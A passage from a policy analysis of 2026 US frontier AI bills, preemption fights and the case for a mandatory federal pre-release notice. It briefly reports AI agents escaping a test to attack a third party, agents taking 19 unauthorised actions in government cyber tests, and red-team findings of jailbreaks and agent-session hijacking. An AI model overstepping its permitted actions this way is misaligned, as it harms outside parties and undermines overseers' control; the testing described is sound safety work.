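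The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to prevent Commerce from repeating the Fable 5 order, unless it gives a different ground, which it could do. Its letter to Anthropic reportedly cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, a risk that need not involve 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The clause would also give little protection to a company that complied with an informal request, as OpenAI did.

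### The June draft behind the bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a 269-page draft that relied on disclosure and audits rather than government approval before release. Its launch duty was the same public report. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows how much else changed by July:

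| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Main company threshold | More than $500 million in revenue | Two tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
| Agency receiving reports | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorised | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders against a model | None in the summary | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
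| State laws displaced | Those aimed specifically at AI model development | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| How long the displacement lasts | Three years | No end date |

The June draft also protected whistleblowers from retaliation. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission because the government would depend heavily on what companies disclosed.

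### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) deals with stopping AI systems that are already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would have to write within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

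A system is covered if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The revenue test could exclude a new model at launch, because it would have earned nothing the year before. A company's existing chatbot might still qualify if the law treated the chatbot, rather than the model behind it, as the system.

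Operators would have 15 days to report a covered incident to Homeland Security. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order the operator to slow the system down or switch it off. Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably would not have covered that breach. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. It also covers only systems offered to third parties, and the breach mostly involved an internal model. The testing exclusion spares companies from reporting every failure that a test is meant to provoke, but it should not extend to agents that leave the test and attack someone else.

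### Bills that would act before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar them from deploying their systems if they did not. Of the bills discussed here, it comes closest to compulsory testing before release.

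Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several other proposals, including Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models. That could mean testing before release, but the law firm does not specify when the tests would happen or whether they would be compulsory.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning the release of "superintelligence" and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Both proposals are bans, which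 go much further than requiring notice. Developers they don't cover would not have to notify the government unless the new agency or safeguards required it.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has caused more argument than the reporting duties. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the people who use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

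Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the laws the bill targets. California could dispute the word "new" by arguing that duties already in force are not new. Section 9(b) would more clearly prevent a state from adding its own notice before release. The bill's definition of transparency includes telling a state about a model's capabilities or deployment when the information relates to catastrophic risk.

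The timing could also leave a gap. Section 9 has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California might lose its power to enforce its own framework rules that day, while the federal duty to publish would not begin until 1 March 2028.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a "harmonized national approach". He argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). That concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but applies less to launch reports, because few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations and the three state laws require nearly the same report.

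The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws generally, so it does not measure the savings from displacing three frontier laws.

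**State legislators.** On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter asking Congress to drop the three-year freeze in the June draft. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They feared that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. It would also have been hard to define what the freeze covered, because developers keep training models after release. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, objects to a long freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI," but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

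**The White House.** The administration has tried to limit state AI laws since Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In February it had opposed Fiefia's own state bill as "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). That bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers, much as the FRONTIER Act would. The administration may therefore have objected to a state imposing these duties, to the duties themselves, or to both.

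On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum federal protections, overriding weaker state laws but keeping stronger ones. A state could then probably require notice before release, because the federal bill has no general duty to give it.

Someone would still have to decide which laws are "more protective". Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had been injured. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its definition of an incident would be narrower. A court could keep the 24-hour deadline for injuries and apply the federal rule to everything else, but companies would then have to follow two rules, which the industry wants to avoid.

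### Where the bills stand after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
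|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; Trahan is revising it but has not released the new text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025; lapses in January unless passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in both houses in September |
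| SAFE AI Act (Warner) | Part of a policy framework released in July |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Planned |

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it may lose its bipartisan support over Trahan's revisions. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

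Democrats could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. It would be hard for that many Republicans to oppose Trump by supporting a bill that kept state laws in force, because he wants fewer state laws.

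Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress begins. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which will give him more influence over the agenda from January. He is also drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, and he opposes federal standards that would stop states from going further.

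## The case for and against a mandatory federal notice

Most of the bills before Congress stop short of a simple notice law, which would require the developer of a frontier model to tell a named agency before releasing it, but would not require the agency's consent. The argument for such a law has five premises:

1. The government can use early notice to reduce harm.
2. Voluntary cooperation will not reliably provide it.
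3. Notice costs developers far less than approval.
4. A duty to notify need not grow into licensing.
5. Officials can protect the information and have the staff to assess it.

### What officials can do with early notice

The best evidence comes from tests that developers have allowed. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs software for its user. Before the launch, it gave prototypes to CAISI and Britain's AISI. Over four rounds of testing, AISI found seven general ways to get past the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI patched all seven, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company still planned to send AISI the updated system for more tests, so AISI may not have checked every fix before the launch.

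AISI's work continued through the launch of GPT-5 that August and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers could take over the agent's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

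CAISI apparently found those flaws after the launch, although early access had helped its team understand the system. This example therefore supports government testing more than it supports early notice.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks before the company deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after deployment, and one finding led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic did not date the individual findings, so it is unclear which fixes came before a launch.

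These fixes all depended on access to a system. A letter giving a model's name, release date and training compute does not provide that access, but it does give officials time to request it, and to help hospitals or utilities repair their software before a model that is good at hacking becomes public. Even early access can fail to reveal a flaw. US officials helped to test Fable 5, but the jailbreak that led to the export order came to light after its launch.

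Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, gives a reason to doubt the value of early warning. He assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind, and argues that better supporting software already gives them similar hacking abilities. But defenders can repair many systems in a few months. If a competitor matched a new model three months after its launch, a notice one month before launch would give defenders four months instead of three to prepare for the competitor's model.

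A notice just before release comes too late for safety researchers who worry about developers using models internally. A duty to notify that began with training or first use would address their concern better. The case for requiring notice holds where notice leads to testing or repairs, but it is weak where officials only file the letter.

### Whether voluntary cooperation is enough

Opponents of a statute can point out that the leading developers already cooperate, sometimes more than a law could require. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. The two teams met about once a week. Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its detection system and spoke to them daily during critical phases. A company that fears punishment might give a regulator only what the law demands.

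A notice law could leave these arrangements in place. Congress could assign the notices to one office and leave testing to another, as the British committee proposed when it recommended a regulator separate from AISI.

Voluntary cooperation also leaves gaps. By May 2026, NIST had announced testing agreements with five developers, but Meta was not one of them. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which could do nothing about it. Companies have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide, as the FDA found with food ingredients.

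The government's commitment can change too. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration sidelined CAISI in June 2026 and that nobody is legally required to act on its findings. A statute would give developers a fixed recipient for their notices, regardless of which officials the president trusted at the time.

But a law would not guarantee useful information. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that covers its safety practices in little detail. A federal notice could be just as uninformative unless Congress or an agency set minimum contents. The second premise is sound, but it supports only a duty that specifies what the notice must contain.

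### The cost of notice and the cost of delay

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argues that a developer has only a few months after release to profit from a frontier model before competitors catch up. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that every week of delay shortens that period. If the period lasted four months, a 30-day wait would take up about a quarter of it. The loss would be smaller if competitors also had to wait.

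A notice requirement burdens companies much less if they don't have to wait before release. A short notice for each launch would probably take less time than the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, which would have taken each of 15 companies about 330 hours a year.

If a law required notice 30 days before release, a developer that was ready to launch in a week would have to delay the launch by more than three weeks. Congress could avoid this by tying the notice to training, as the EU does. The developer could then send it months before the model was ready.

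Industry groups such as the Business Roundtable object to overlapping rules, and a federal notice would add to the paperwork that three states require of developers. But much of the content would be the same, so Congress could let developers send a draft of the state transparency report, with the training compute and any redacted passages added.

Open-source developers have more reason to worry about the law's scope than about the form. A volunteer who fine-tunes a published model has no legal department and may release a new version every week. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all such people if the law did not count the original developer's compute toward their total.

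**Competition with China.** An American law would not slow a Chinese laboratory serving its own market, so a mandatory wait could help Chinese companies catch up. Ball adds that investment in American data centres depends on having customers around the world, and that nobody will spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve 100 approved companies. These are good arguments against long waits and restricted launches, but weak ones against a notice that doesn't delay the launch. The third premise is the best supported of the five.

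### Whether notice would turn into licensing

Ball also wrote the Foundation for American Innovation essay on de facto licensing. He and other critics can cite June 2026, when a forced withdrawal and a restricted launch came within weeks of a voluntary programme. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, OpenAI's restricted launch had no public list of approved organisations and no way to apply. *Fable 6*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a release now probably needs agreement from several offices, starting with Commerce and the Pentagon. With a compulsory notice, every one of those offices would know when to intervene.

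But the government did all this without a notice law, and to two companies that had already shown it their models, so keeping notice voluntary did not protect either of them.

A new duty to notify would make more difference to a developer that currently has little contact with federal officials. Officials would learn its release date and could ask it to delay. An open-weight developer would probably face the most pressure, because officials would know they could not undo the release.

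Merger law shows that the government can require notice without requiring approval. But the antitrust agencies need a court order to block a merger, whereas the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter.

A clause stating that notice is not a licence would therefore be too weak. The executive order already contains such a clause, which did not prevent the export order. Congress would also have to limit how officials used their other powers against a developer that had given notice. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do this, but only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk.

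Developers might also come to accept licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A large company might prefer a predictable approval process to the risk of another sudden order, especially if smaller competitors found approval harder to get.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A notice law does not have to become a licensing system, but the events of June suggest that it could unless Congress also restricted the powers officials used then.

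### Confidentiality and staff

CAISI is the obvious civilian agency to assess the notices, but it is small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That budget is about a seventh of the estimated chip cost of one training run at the state threshold. A loan spread over two years raised the money available in 2026 to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

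| CAISI's annual funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Available in fiscal 2026, including the loan | About $15 million |
| Bill approved by the House science committee | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal version | $26 million |
| Obernolte's estimate of the eventual need | Close to $100 million |

The bill would still leave CAISI with less funding than IFP considers the minimum for basic evaluations and baseline standards. Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million but withdrew his amendment because he did not yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

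CAISI's exact headcount is unclear. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press reported that AISI's funding was about eight times CAISI's, and the loan may account for much of the difference.

Staff turnover adds to the problem. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). NIST has lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office, CyberScoop reports. Its Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year and has 289 left. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that private companies can easily outbid the government for AI testers.

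He has also described CAISI's job in different ways. At one hearing he wanted it to focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In July he supported more money for testing models. An agency that is good at writing standards may not be able to judge a new model in two weeks.

Safety researchers could reasonably fear that a weak agency would collect notices without examining them, while the public assumed someone had checked the models. Bullock responds that the government cannot build expertise in days or even months, so it should start before it faces a crisis. This position has some conservative support. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress increase CAISI's funding and protect its mission from political turnover.

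The workload could also be manageable, since Commerce expected few companies to exceed its 2024 thresholds. A small team could read short notices and choose which models to test, but it could not examine every model in depth on the present budget.

A notice is easier to protect if it contains less information, and it does not need to include model weights or details of unpatched software flaws. Testing carries more risk than a notice, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

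Civil-liberties organisations have the opposite concern, that officials will keep too much secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology helped lead the campaign to have the federal framework published. A law could address both concerns by keeping technical details confidential and requiring the process to be made public.

The fifth premise is only partly true today. The government can probably handle short notices, but it would need a larger and more stable testing body to make full use of them.

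### What the Constitution allows

**Authority from Congress.** Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer.

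*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no existing agency has a general power to restrict frontier models. Mark and Scher both work for AI safety organisations and favour approval before release, so they have no obvious reason to understate the government's powers.

Congress would save time by writing the main terms into the statute. If it left them to an agency, White House review of the proposed rule could take up to 90 days, public comment would usually take another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule could take up to 90 more. Not counting drafting, these steps would take seven or eight months if both reviews ran the full time. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or waiving some of the steps.

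**Compelled disclosure.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual and uncontroversial statements in lawyers' advertisements. Courts disagree about how far this lenient test extends beyond advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

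A notice limited to a model's name, training compute and release date would probably be easy to defend, especially if it went to an agency confidentially. A duty to publish an opinion on whether the model's benefits to society outweigh its risks would be easier to challenge.

**Prior restraint.** If the law made developers wait to release a model, they could argue that it restrained speech before publication. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of language models is protected speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms people write but not a model's weights, because weights instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas to people. An open-weight developer could reply that it publishes weights so that other researchers can study and discuss them.

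If courts did treat a release as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to accept a licensing scheme with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a release;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A law that regulated releases regardless of what a model could say might not need all four. But a test for biological weapon instructions depends on the content of the model's answers, so a court might demand a compelling public interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher think national security could be that compelling interest. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on support for terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

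A notice without a waiting period is much safer because it does not stop anyone from publishing. A statute modelled on the GPT-5.6 preview would be harder to defend because officials had published no standard and OpenAI had no fixed date after which it could launch.

### Clauses that would answer the objections

Published triggers would help small and open-source developers, who can't tell whether the present federal review applies to them. De Mooy proposes that developers should be able to predict this before a training run ends, which a public compute threshold would make possible. The agency could still designate a model below the threshold because of a dangerous capability, but it should have to tell the developer in writing before any duty began.

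If Congress wanted time for testing as well as notice, a fixed review period with release allowed by default at the end would limit the delay. Under a 30-day review, a developer that filed on 1 March could launch on 31 March unless the agency had used a specific legal power to stop it. The agency might try to extend the review by calling the notice incomplete or asking more questions, much as a second request extends the waiting period in merger law. Congress could limit the agency to one 15-day extension, so the developer could launch by 15 April at the latest unless the agency had a legal ground to stop it.

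Safety researchers may object that a slow agency would let a dangerous model through. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to pair the review deadline with an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act and to fund the agency properly before the first review begins.

Written reasons would address Ball's complaint that nobody knows what a developer must do to satisfy officials. De Mooy would limit a review to five possible outcomes:

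- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length while the agency gathers evidence;
- restriction under a named legal power.

The agency would have to explain its choice using published standards, and a court could then compare the explanation with the evidence. Without this record, a judge would have little to review.

De Mooy also wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority. This would be a real change from export controls, where appeals stay within the Commerce Department. The appeal would have to be fast, since the controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. A ten-day limit would suit a product that may earn most of its money in its first few months. The decision should also specify what the developer must change to get the restriction lifted.

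Public statistics would help outsiders detect favouritism and judge whether reviews were achieving anything. Calls for publication come from the administration's own party as well as its opponents. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026). His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents publication as a way to maintain America's competitive edge.

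So few companies train frontier models that detailed statistics could reveal an unannounced product. If the agency reported one notice in March, competitors might guess whose it was. Yearly totals would reveal less, and the agency could leave out secret models until their developers released them. But De Mooy would require prompt public notice of any restriction, because customers need to know why a product has disappeared. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if it kept failing, its review power could expire unless Congress renewed it.
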